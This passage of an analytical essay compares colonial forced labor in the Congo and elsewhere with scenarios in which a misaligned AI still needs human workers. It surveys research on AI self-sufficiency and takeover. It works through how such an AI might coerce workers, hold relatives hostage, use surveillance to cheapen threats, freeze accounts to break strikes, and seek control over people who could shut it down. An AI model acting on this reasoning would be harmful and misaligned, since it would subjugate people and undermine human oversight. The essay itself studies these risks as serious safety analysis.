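The company went on using force while it built clinics. In 1922 the government had legalized whipping to make men complete their contracts. It admitted in a 1925 report that recruiters took men against their will, although the law forbade it. The company kept recruiting until 1960, though less harshly, and recruits had worse prospects than volunteers. A recruit from Ruanda-Urundi, the neighboring Belgian territory, started at 1.50 francs a day and could reach 3, while a volunteer could eventually earn 25.

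The welfare program was also a means of control. In 1938 a manager at a rival mine in Northern Rhodesia wrote admiringly that the company treated women and children as "the mine's strength" and kept them under its discipline. The colonial government did not allow African unions until 1946. From 1938 the company paid small pensions, but only to men who returned to their villages.

When the Depression reduced its need for labor, the company cut its workforce from 18,517 in 1930 to 5,065 in 1932. With so many men looking for work, mining companies could neglect conditions in the compounds and still find workers, and accidents increased. In 1932 the companies on both sides of the border agreed to coordinate wages. Real wages in Katanga fell by nearly a quarter between 1931 and 1936, but stayed well above their level of the early 1920s. By then the company had housing, schools and experienced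 workers that it would have been foolish to give up.

#### Two neighbors that chose differently

The copper mines in Northern Rhodesia paid wages similar to those in Katanga but offered poorer housing, schooling and medical care. The companies could count on a steady supply of men who came voluntarily for a few months and went home to farm. These men were freer than the recruits in Katanga, and the companies had less reason to look after them. In 1935, after a tax increase, miners rioted over rations, accident compensation and police brutality, and mine police killed six of them. The government then pressed the companies to improve welfare.

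South African gold mining is harder to reconcile with the idea that a long-lived industry will come to treat its workers well. The mines depended on African miners for decades, yet the miners' real wages rose by only about 29 percent between 1921 and 1956, while those in Katanga more than quadrupled. Juif and Frankema do not fully explain the difference, but they describe an industry built on migrant labor and a strict color bar, which reserved skilled jobs for whites. Such an industry could depend on African labor permanently without needing to keep any individual miner for long.

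### Comparing the cases

The table lists Katanga twice because the same company, making the same product, changed how it treated its workers. "Replacement cost" means the cost to whoever controlled the workers' conditions, which could be much lower than the cost to the owner or the colony.

| Case | Could workers leave? | Replacement cost | Skill required | Time horizon | Outside scrutiny | Outcome |
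|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free State (Abir) | Rarely; sentries and hostages | Low for agents | Low, though vines needed careful cutting | About three years for agents, decades on paper for owners | Weak before 1903 | Mass death |
| Putumayo | Rarely; guards and raids | Low; managers raided other villages | Low | Short | Almost none before 1909 | Mass death |
| South West Africa, camps | No | Very low; firms hired by the month | Low | Months | Some, mainly from Germany | About 45% of prisoners died |
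| Upper Guinea | Often; they could sell to rivals | High; a buyer lost the supply | Low | Repeated seasons | No campaign like the one over the Congo | Paid trade, with some slavery |
| Katanga, 1910s | Many deserted | Low; men came from Rhodesia | Mostly low | About seven months | Rhodesian labor inspector | 7–14% died each year |
| Katanga, from 1927 | Partly; contracts bound them | High | Rising | Three years, often longer | Rhodesian inspector until 1933 | Better pay, food and care, with coercion |

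Workers' ability to refuse and the cost of replacing them match the outcomes best. Skill explains less than Fenoaltea's distinction might suggest, since gatherers in Guinea did much the same work as gatherers in the Congo, with different outcomes. In the two worst rubber cases, scrutiny came too late for us to know what effect it would have had from the start. In Katanga, an inspector was working at the mines under an agreement with Northern Rhodesia before conditions improved much.

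Even this pattern rests on only six rows of the table. If each of the five features could be either high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table contains at most six. The features also tend to occur together. Employers who could stop people from leaving usually had cheap replacements and short time horizons as well, so it is hard to say which feature mattered. In Katanga, several things changed within a few years, and the company partly chose its own time horizon. It wrote longer contracts because workers had become expensive, so the contracts were as much a result of the change as a cause of it.

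The choice of cases also affects the result. The Congo and the Putumayo are famous because so many people died there, and the same man investigated both. Places where armed employers treated people tolerably, or where everyone died and no consul came, left less of a record. South West Africa differs from the rest because the killing began as a war, and a theory about employers may do little to explain the actions of a general who wanted to destroy an enemy.

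The outcomes also cannot be ranked precisely, because a death rate in a camp, a fall in a regional population and the price of a pound of rubber are different measures. No comparable death rate exists for the gatherers of Upper Guinea. A fair test would need many districts with similar people and products, some where workers could leave and some where they could not, and population counts before and after. Lowes and Montero came closest by comparing villages on either side of the Abir and Anversoise borders, but both sides were in the Free State.

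## Arguments that an AI needing human workers would be safe

### What AI still needs people for

If everyone stopped working tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop too. People run the power plants and chip factories, repair the grid and mine the raw materials. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls machines "adequate" in an industry once they can produce anything at all there without people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that no major industry has reached that point. Farms would produce nothing without people, even though they probably depend on machines for well over 90 percent of their yields.

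Nobody has counted how many people AI needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed tens of millions. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number over time.

For now, demand for these workers is growing. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the American energy sector, which employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, will need 500,000 more by 2030 because of AI. LinkUp's *Where AI is growing labor demand* reports that job listings for data-center electricians have increased more than tenfold and that Google, Meta and BlackRock have pledged over $265 million to train workers. Job listings measure how many workers employers lack rather than how many AI needs, but companies probably wouldn't pay for this training if machines could do the work.

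Automation is also growing. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the five million now in use are more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Humanoid robots, which could in principle take over jobs designed for people, are much rarer. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that nearly 25,000 were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year before. Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a count of 19,100, while Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body of more than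 40,000 for China alone. Some humanoid robots work on factory lines, but only on trial.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide for an AI

The research group AI Impacts applied the dependence argument to AI in a post called "A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself". TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had warned in 2022 that a conflict with a powerful AI could kill everyone within a second. It argues that the AI would probably lose this conflict too:

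1. AI needs electricity, and people run the power plants and replace the parts that break.
2. The chips it runs on last about five to seven years.
3. Making new ones requires an extremely complicated supply chain. A few companies around the world control each step, and their engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would not destroy the people who keep it running.

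An AI would need electricity much more urgently than new chips. Suppose its chips last six years and are evenly spread in age. If it could keep the power on but couldn't make chips, it would lose about a sixth of its computing capacity each year, so it would have several years to learn how to make them. Without people to repair the grid, it might lose power sooner than that.

The post accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but argues that it would be risking its future if it killed everyone before testing whether it could do them. The tests would be hard to hide, because people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

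An AI might also enslave the skilled workers, or persuade them to help it, until it had learned their skills. According to the post, this could work if the AI got all of the relevant people to cooperate, but that would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the workers are spread across the world. However, most of them already work for employers, so an AI that controlled the employers might need to persuade far fewer people. The rest might not know whom they were working for.

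The post also admits that an AI might have no long-term goals, and so no such reason to preserve itself. The argument would then fail, but the AI would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. Even an AI with long-term goals might act against them, as some people do when they commit murder-suicide.

One commenter objected that the author had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious ways around some of the obstacles. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

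Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that the AI will not exterminate the people it needs. Suppose an AI needs 50 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess, and each of them needs nine other people to grow food, provide medical care and so on. That makes 500 million people, or about 6 percent of the world's population. The argument gives the AI no reason to spare the rest. Nor does it give the AI a reason to pay the 500 million well or leave them free to quit, because an AI that managed to enslave the engineers would still depend on them.

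### Self-sufficient AI

The protection ends when AI no longer needs people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defined this point as self-sufficiency, when an AI population has enough machines and robots to keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new power plants. Having the skills would not be enough. If people had still been doing all the repairs at power plants, an AI capable of operating repair robots might not be able to build them in time.

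Cotra chose this milestone because misaligned AIs would have to reach it before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. She does not conclude that people would be safe until then. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. She also thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work.

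In the debate, Cotra said AI would more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years. He gave it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening.

Cotra and Lee disagreed partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack intelligence, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can heal, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot prototype may need repairs after a few days. He also expects useful machines to spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he had seen small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to be everywhere, but they still weren't everywhere when the debate took place.

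The sales figures give some idea of what Cotra's forecast requires. IDC expects companies to ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030. If they ship about 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to roughly double every year to reach that number. If the doubling continued, companies would ship about 95 million robots from 2030 through 2036, close to the low end of the 100 million to a billion that Lee mentioned as a replacement for human workers. But sales of few products keep doubling for that long, and robots that break down every week would not replace many people.

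Cotra and Lee also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She added that AI might avoid needing robots by directing laboratory research into tiny self-copying machines.

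#### Workers with earpieces

AI may stop needing human expertise before it stops needing human workers. Cotra described people with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly describes AI systems that draw up designs and manage the people who build them.

Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he didn't think the people would "put up with that" and said he hoped they wouldn't. He didn't explain what they could do about it.

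The number of people the AI needed would also matter. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough, with millions of robots doing most of the work. Lee thought it would take far more, probably tens of millions. Even if a robot does 99 percent of a job, someone has to be there for the rest, and these jobs are scattered, so an AI that needs something from a mine in Chile needs a person at that mine.

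Cotra thinks the number of people an AI needs matters well before it reaches zero. Once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might get by with a group that it had coerced or that had willingly taken its side. Everyone else would lose whatever protection their usefulness had given them, even though the AI still could not survive without humans.

### Whether usefulness leads to trade

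In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would be kind to us because they would need us. He reasoned that "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals" (quoted in Lo and Zhao, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 2026).

In a post on the AI Impacts blog, Katja Grace (2023) made a more careful case that usefulness leads to trade. She was responding to people who argue that AI won't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. She sums up their view as "Why negotiate when you can steal?" They assume that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did have something, we could just take it.

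Grace replies that ants could do a lot of work for us that we can't get by stealing. They could clean the insides of pipes, drive off other insects or carry glue into cracks. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and that we could hire them for around $5 in sugar or something similar, probably enough to get the floor of a small cafeteria cleaned. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. An AI could talk to us, so we wouldn't have this problem with it.

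She accepts that AI will probably do everything people do eventually, but this may happen long after AI becomes very powerful. Until then, people might still be useful in many small ways. Even someone with no skills can at least offer to get out of the way.

A common reply is that we communicate with some useful animals and still don't trade with them. A dog can learn what earns it a biscuit, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds, and people often kill dogs that attack someone. Beekeepers take honey from their hives and leave cheaper syrup in its place. One could call this an exchange, since these animals get food and shelter and some species are far more numerous than they would be in the wild, but the animals have no say in the terms.

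Grace is right that nobody can steal a service from an ant. But anyone who can make an offer to a creature can also threaten it. One of her own examples of a simple deal with ants is "go over there and we won't kill you". Slaves could talk with their owners, which allowed the owners to give them orders.

#### Two models of mutual need

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines the hope that AI and people will stay good partners because they need each other. He quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who says people keep their bargaining power while they remain indispensable. Mohseni objects that bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if the negotiations failed. If the AI could hurt them badly in that event, they might accept terms that left them worse off than if AI had never existed.

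In his model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI cares only about its own goals. It uses these symbols:

- *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without any people.
- *x*ₕ is the share of the resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- *x̄* is the share that keeps them able to work.

If people get a share *x* and work, the AI produces 1 − *x* of what it could with all the resources. If it keeps everything and does without people, it produces *θ*. So, unless people can impose costs on it, it will give up at most 1 − *θ*. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

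*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

Suppose people need 20 percent of the resources to be as well off as before and 5 percent to keep working. An AI that could produce 90 percent of its output without human workers would give up at most 10 percent. That would keep people working but leave them worse off than before AI.

An AI that could produce only 70 percent as much alone as with human workers would gain from any deal that gave people less than 30 percent of the joint output, so a good deal for people is possible but not guaranteed. If people were in no position to refuse, an AI that negotiated well could push their share down toward 5 percent, below which it would lose their work. In this model, the weak conclusion can therefore hold even when the strong one, that the AI will treat people well, is false.

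Lo and Zhao reach a similar result without assuming that the AI plans ahead. They model competing families of AI systems that spread at different rates. When a shared failure disables many systems at once, people help restore them. Helpful systems can spread if people first restore the systems that have helped them. That advantage can disappear if people can't tell which systems helped, or if the systems can restore themselves.

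An AI family's need for people in general is not enough to make it safe. If it makes people richer and they use the money to support every AI family equally, its rivals gain as much without helping anyone. People also have a reason to let others check that AI behaves well, since everyone benefits when it does.

In the model, if the AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, their dependence on human workers prevents human extinction. As the number of people falls, AI recovers less well from failures, so there is less AI to harm those who remain. But the surviving population can still be too small and too badly treated to grow.

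### Why governments look after people

Some writers argue that governments and companies have treated people well partly because they needed their work, and warn that the good treatment will end when AI can do the work instead.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful organizations care about ordinary people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can use votes or the threat of revolt to affect who holds power. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings has a reason to build schools. Technology companies that compete for skilled staff offer high salaries and free meals. If AI did the work, the money would come from AI companies, and governments and employers would lose much of their reason to spend it on people.

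Drago and Laine's main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty. A government that lives off oil does not need productive citizens. Some rulers still look after people whose work they hardly need, and Drago and Laine admit that the pattern has such exceptions. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

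Drago and Laine also discuss the Congo, but as a present-day case of the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Leopold's rubber trade fits their theory less well because it required so much labor. The AI Impacts post, Grace's post and the debate between Cotra and Lee do not mention the Congo.

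In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument. They describe states' apparent service to their people as a "byproduct of their dependence on human participation and support". States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which encouraged them to provide education and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or join a coup. AI could take over all of these roles, so a government might lose its reasons to serve people even if no one planned it.

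Neither work claims that people are safe whenever someone needs their labor. Drago and Laine's technology workers do well because they can choose among offers from several companies. The soldiers in *Gradual Disempowerment* have influence because they carry the weapons. Both groups can refuse to work, so their treatment is not evidence that being needed protects people who cannot refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues write that even the societies that committed genocide still relied on humans. In their view, this left people with some influence and meant that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. They warn that AI could remove this limit. But eventual collapse would come too late for many of the people living under such a system.

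## How far the Congo case applies to AI

Suppose a misaligned AI took Leopold's place. It has enough money, machines and human allies that no government can easily shut it down, but it can't yet run mines, power plants and chip factories without people. The four premises of the dependence argument then apply to the AI as they did to the king. Any part of the comparison below without a cited source is inference.

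### Would the AI need people, and for how long?

The Free State needed Congolese labor for as long as it existed, but an AI might be able to exploit human labor only briefly. While it depends on people for everything, it is probably too weak to rule them, and once it can rule them easily, it may have no use for their work. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone", where an AI can control people but still gains from their labor or has something to fear from them. Bales leaves open whether any AI will ever be in this zone.

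He adds that an AI could be strong at the skills that help it seize power and weak at others. This seems the most likely way into the zone, because AI has advanced much faster in intellectual work than in handling objects. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a period when AI does the thinking and directs large numbers of people in physical work. They estimate, very roughly, that this could raise physical output tenfold. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers who moved into manual jobs might double the manual workforce.

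Each worker would then be worth more to the AI. Rubber gatherers also became more valuable when the price of rubber rose, but the companies responded with more force because the gatherers could not refuse to work. Davidson and Hadshar think that wages for physical work might rise in this period, unless too many people moved into it.

How long an AI would need human workers depends on how fast robots multiply. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, but Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots capable of building more robots could double in about one. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry and gets a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy. Suppose an AI needs 500 million robots to replace its human workers, and starts from the five million that factories use now. The number must double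 between six and seven times, which would take less than seven years at one doubling a year, but about forty at the recent pace. The faster pace applies only once robots can do all the work of making robots, so the AI would still need people for some years before it began.

Once an AI no longer needs human labor, it could harm people without hating them. In an interview summarized by Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he expects human extinction by default, because a superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people. He puts the chance of a better future at roughly 25 to 30 percent.

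### Would violence cost the AI any work?

Abir's violence killed gatherers and drove others away, but for years it also made the rest work so much harder that the company got more rubber. This worked because gathering took mostly effort, which fear can produce. Making chips and running power plants takes a great deal of care. Suppose a chip factory costs $20 billion and employs 4,000 people, which is $5 million per worker. A resentful technician there could spoil weeks of production before anyone noticed. By Fenoaltea's reasoning, an AI should want these people to be content. This is one of the best reasons to expect an AI to treat workers better than Abir did.

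It applies mostly to engineers and technicians. In their debate, Cotra and Lee also discussed more physical work. Lee's examples included mining, logging and climbing telephone poles to replace cables. An AI could get much of this work done with threats, as Abir did.

AI could also reduce the skill a job requires. Davidson and Hadshar note that manual workers might become easier to substitute for one another if an AI watched and advised each of them at work. If a novice taking instructions through an earpiece can do a technician's job, the AI loses less by driving the technician away.

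Surveillance would make fear more effective in some jobs. An AI that watched every cut could have punished the frightened men who ruined Abir's vines. But if Fenoaltea is right that anxiety interferes with thought, closer surveillance will not help a frightened technician think clearly.

Better surveillance would also remove one reason for punishment. An AI that could see how hard a man had searched would gain nothing by flogging him when he found only poor vines. People under such an AI might be punished less often than Abir's gatherers and still have less chance to disobey.

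### Would the loss fall on whoever decided?

Abir's agents earned commissions and went home after three years. An AI could use copies of itself as managers, which would earn no commissions, and could count deaths as accurately as it counted output. If the copies all had the same goals, a worker's death would be a loss to all of them. Such an AI would come closer than Leopold to being the single far-sighted owner in the earlier example, who chose the moderate quota because it brought in twice as much rubber over thirty years.

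But an AI might plan a million years ahead and still expect to need human workers for only seven years. In the same example, the village would supply 70,000 kilograms over seven years under the moderate quota and about 78,000 under the harsh one. The AI would get more from the harsh quota however patient it was, because it would not need the lost workers after the seventh year.

An AI that depends on human workers could bring forward the date when it no longer needs them. Leopold had no control over when plantations would undercut his rubber, but an AI could have its workers build the robots that would replace them. Every extra hour they worked would then help bring that date closer, which would give the AI a reason that Leopold lacked to drive them harder.

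An AI might also expect to lose control soon. Companies often replace their models, and a model that expected its successor to have other goals would be in much the same position as an Abir agent in his third year. Several AIs with different goals could also compete for the same workers. Each would then have a reason to use them up before a rival took them, as the traders on the Putumayo did.

At first, an AI would need human guards to force anyone to work. This favors safety, since Leopold's soldiers mutinied several times and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator's police can refuse orders. But guards would have interests of their own, as Abir's sentries did, and might abuse people in ways that gained the AI nothing. Robot guards would end both this abuse and the chance of mutiny.

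### Would good treatment be the cheapest way to get the work?

Force was easy to use in the Congo because the villagers had few modern weapons and no government to defend them. An AI that tried to force people to work today would find it far harder. The chip industry alone depends on several countries with modern armies or powerful allies. If an AI seized engineers in Taiwan, it would still need machines from the Netherlands, whose government would by then know about the threat.

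Bales argues that people would probably retaliate against an AI that used force, perhaps by trying to shut it down, and could get help from other AI systems, so peaceful trade might be a safer way for the AI to get human labor. He also cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely because losing any one of them matters less. Bales suggests that trade might therefore do most to keep the peace if there were only one advanced AI. But people would then have no other AI to ally with against it, so it is unclear whether one advanced AI or several would be safer.

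People are also a threat to an AI because they can shut it down. Bales lists this as a reason for an AI to seek power over people, alongside the value of their labor. An AI might want to control anyone who could cut a cable, build a rival system or vote for a shutdown, even if it did not need their work.

It might do so without open force, through the economic pressure or social manipulation that Bales mentions. Leopold gained the Congo largely through diplomacy. Governments that had come to rely on money from AI could be as slow to object as the powers that let him acquire it.

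#### How surveillance changes the price of a threat

In the earlier example, a company made 30 francs a fortnight from a gatherer it paid, and threatening him instead saved it another 7. Suppose each fortnight of threats brings a probability *p* that he dies or flees for good, and the company expects to need him for *T* more fortnights. Ignoring interest, the threat is cheaper roughly as long as

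7 > *p* × 30 × *T*, or *T* < 7 / (30*p*).

If *p* is 1 percent, the limit is about 23 fortnights, so the company does better to pay any man it will need for more than eleven months. If closer surveillance and better medicine cut *p* to 0.1 percent, the limit rises to 233 fortnights, or about nine years. The workers would live longer, but the AI would have less reason to pay them, because it could threaten them with little risk of losing them.

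Surveillance could also make it harder for people to refuse together. In the example of the 100 villages, a general refusal protected people because the army could attack only five villages a month. An AI that controlled the banks could freeze every household's account on the same day, so joining a general refusal would not make anyone safer. The strike would still stop the AI's work, and the outcome would depend on whether the strikers ran out of food before the AI ran out of something it needed.

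#### Who could stop it

Leopold's victims could appeal to people in Britain and Belgium whom he could not coerce. An AI would have no home country whose voters might feel ashamed of it. As long as several governments remained independent, they could press for an end to the abuse, as Britain did, if news of it reached them over networks the AI did not control. If an AI ruled everywhere, its victims would have no outsiders to appeal to.

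Bueno de Mesquita argues that rulers who are free to choose always make the group whose support they need as small as possible. Leopold needed officials and soldiers, and he had to keep the Belgian parliament from turning against him. An AI with automated guards and managers might need nobody's support, even if it still needed millions of people to work for it.

Such an AI could still treat people well if it wanted to. Bueno de Mesquita notes that a ruler with few supporters to pay has money left over for good works. He names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as civic-minded autocrats, though he thinks there have been few of them. How the AI treated people would depend on its goals, and a misaligned AI is one whose makers failed to get its goals right.

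### An AI that needs three million people

Suppose an AI needs three million workers, or about one in 2,700 of the world's eight billion people. Suppose also that each worker needs nine others to provide food, housing and medical care, and that each of these 30 million people has three relatives who do none of this work.

| Group | Number | Share of humanity | What the AI wants from them |
|---|---|---|---|
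| Workers | 3 million | 0.04% | Their labor |
| People who feed, house and treat them | 27 million | 0.3% | Healthy workers |
| Relatives of both groups | 90 million | 1.1% | The workers' cooperation |
| Everyone else | 7.88 billion | 98.5% | Replacements, if it runs short |

The AI has a strong reason not to kill all three million workers before it can replace them. As in the rubber villages, how careful it has to be with any one worker depends on how many others can do the same job. If only ten specialists know how to run a certain machine, each of them is much safer than any one of 100,000 people who load trucks, but only until the AI learns what the specialists know.

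The relatives are useful because the workers care about them. The AI might keep them safe and well housed so that the workers stay, as the mining company in Katanga eventually did. It might also hold them hostage, as Abir did.

The rest of the population makes the workers easier to replace. There are more than 2,600 other people for each worker, and an AI that can train a novice through an earpiece could use almost any healthy adult among them. The Katanga mines did little to keep their men from dying as long as they could cheaply recruit more from Northern Rhodesia.

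On the other hand, Domar's argument implies that so many spare workers would make forced labor less likely, because poor people with no land would work for very little. If the AI controlled much of the world's food or money, millions of people might volunteer for its jobs, and it could even treat the few it chose quite well. The rubber gatherers suffered because a ruler wanted their labor, so they would be a poor model for most of humanity, whose danger in this scenario would come from the AI not wanting their labor.

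What happened to those people would depend on what else the AI wanted, because they use land, electricity and raw materials that it might want too. Bales argues that an AI with modest goals would need few resources and could leave people enough to live well, while an AI whose goals had no upper limit might take almost everything. Such an AI could ruin people without ruling them, even if it had nothing to gain from their work and nothing to fear from them.

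Research on past massacres gives some reason for concern. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents a model in which governments are most likely to commit mass killings where natural resources are lucrative and labor is unproductive. Political polarization and limits on how a government can share the resource revenue also raise the risk. Data on countries and ethnic groups supported the model. Civil conflicts differ greatly from the case of AI, but the 7.88 billion would be living on resources that the AI could use while producing little that it valued.

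The AI's ignorance of which people it needs might protect more people than the need itself. If it did not know which three million people it depended on, it would risk its own survival by attacking humanity at large. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts a period when robots and AI do most of the work and nobody is sure how hard it would be to replace the remaining people. Governments could use the map of the production chain that she wants to see that people were losing this protection, but an AI could also use it to see whom it could do without.

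The number of people the AI needs would not stay at three million either. If it halved every year, it would fall to about 3,000 in ten years, few enough that the AI could rely on willing helpers alone.

### Objections to the comparison

#### An AI would not have human motives

Some of the violence in the Congo had little to do with rubber. The men who committed it were often frightened or ill, and many despised Africans. An AI might not have that fear, illness or contempt, or the beliefs about race that led General von Trotha to try to destroy the Herero.

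This objection accounts for many of the killings, but not for the hostages. The Abir agent at Bongandanga disliked taking women hostage but did it because it worked. An AI would need no prejudice to conclude the same. Bueno de Mesquita, citing mainly Mobutu, likewise argues that racism is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain bad government in Africa.

Human motives also helped to end Leopold's rule. Missionaries reported the abuses because they were horrified, and readers in Britain were ashamed or angry enough to act. AI systems learn from human writing and may pick up some of this decency along with human prejudice. But if an AI picked up neither, probably no one inside its system would object to how it treated people.

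#### The Congo is one extreme case

People study the Free State because so many died there, and a case chosen for its terrible outcome cannot show how common such outcomes are. It can refute the claim that rulers never brutalize the people whose labor they need, but not the more modest claim that dependence makes mass killing less likely. The results of Esteban and colleagues support the modest claim, since governments in their model have less reason to kill people whose labor is productive. But avoiding mass killing is a low standard, because a government can meet it and still enslave people.

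#### Being needed has often given people power

In *The perennial alignment problem*, Freestone collects examples of rulers who had to share power with people they needed. Ordinary Athenians rowed the warships that defended their city, and Aristotle thought this had made Athens too democratic. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, during a war it could not fight without them. By contrast, oil-producing states are 50 percent more likely to have autocratic rulers, according to a study Freestone cites. He concludes that rulers need their people when they depend on their labor, but not when they can live off oil revenue.

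Leopold needed the harvest more than most kings did, but the Congolese gatherers lacked the Athenian rowers' position. The rowers served together in the fleet, where the city could not easily coerce them. Britain had also needed the women who worked in its munitions factories, but its reform excluded many of them because women had to be at least thirty to vote. These examples suggest that being needed gives people power when they can withhold their work together and survive the response.

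#### Powerful agents usually learn to coexist

Another objection comes from biology and game theory. Species with conflicting interests rarely wipe each other out. Some cooperate, as in Ethiopia, where gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young and the wolves hunt nearby rodents instead. Others avoid each other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, but most ignore each other, as people ignore plankton. A more capable AI would be better at killing us, but also better at cooperating with us or staying out of our way. On this argument, greater capability is no reason to expect a worse outcome than usual.

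This final step doesn't follow. Suppose an AI would gain 50 units of resources by eliminating a group of people, but would use 100 units to eliminate them and 20 to avoid them. Elimination would leave it 50 units worse off and avoidance only 20, so it avoids them. If it becomes ten times as capable and each option uses a tenth as many resources, elimination would leave it 40 units better off, while avoidance would leave it 2 worse off. The AI now prefers to kill them, even though the resources needed for both options fell by the same proportion.

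The count of peaceful relationships between species is also less reassuring than it looks, because most pairs of species want nothing from each other, whereas an AI that needs workers cannot leave people alone. A closer comparison is with the animals people use. Cattle are in no danger of extinction, and a biologist could call their relationship with humans stable. By the same standard, the Free State and its rubber gatherers coexisted for more than a decade. The argument from coexistence therefore supports the conclusion that an AI would not exterminate the people it needs, but gives little support to the stronger conclusion that it would treat them well.

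People might improve their odds by making cooperation more attractive to AIs. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving legal freedoms to AI systems, including those whose goals differ from ours. They could then pursue their goals openly, with less reason to deceive people or escape. Trade might then serve an AI better than force, but only if courts could still enforce its agreements against it. Leopold ignored the free-trade promise in the Berlin Act for years because no one made him comply.

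#### Power need not come at other people's expense

Bales questions whether powerful AI would disempower people. He distinguishes power over others from the power to achieve things. Gaining illegitimate power over someone always comes at that person's expense. But a researcher who cures cancer can gain wealth and influence while making patients more capable too. An AI that seeks power mainly seeks the power to achieve its goals, which it could gain without disempowering people.

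He then describes three kinds of loss that might follow anyway. In *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people can no longer build good lives for themselves. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its say in how civilization develops. These losses need not occur together. For example, an AI might leave people comfortable on Earth while it decided the future of the rest of the galaxy. The gatherers in the Congo suffered all three, if disenfranchisement is applied to their own society rather than to humanity as a whole.

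Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions, above all that some AIs will have goals of enormous scope and abilities far greater than ours. He finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and is skeptical of AI takeover, though he regards the question as unsettled. The Free State offers no evidence about what goals AIs will have, but it bears more directly on another claim he leaves open, that force would get more out of human workers than peaceful cooperation. Leopold's agents found force cheaper against people who had few guns and nowhere safe to go. Very few of the engineers who keep AI running today are in that position.
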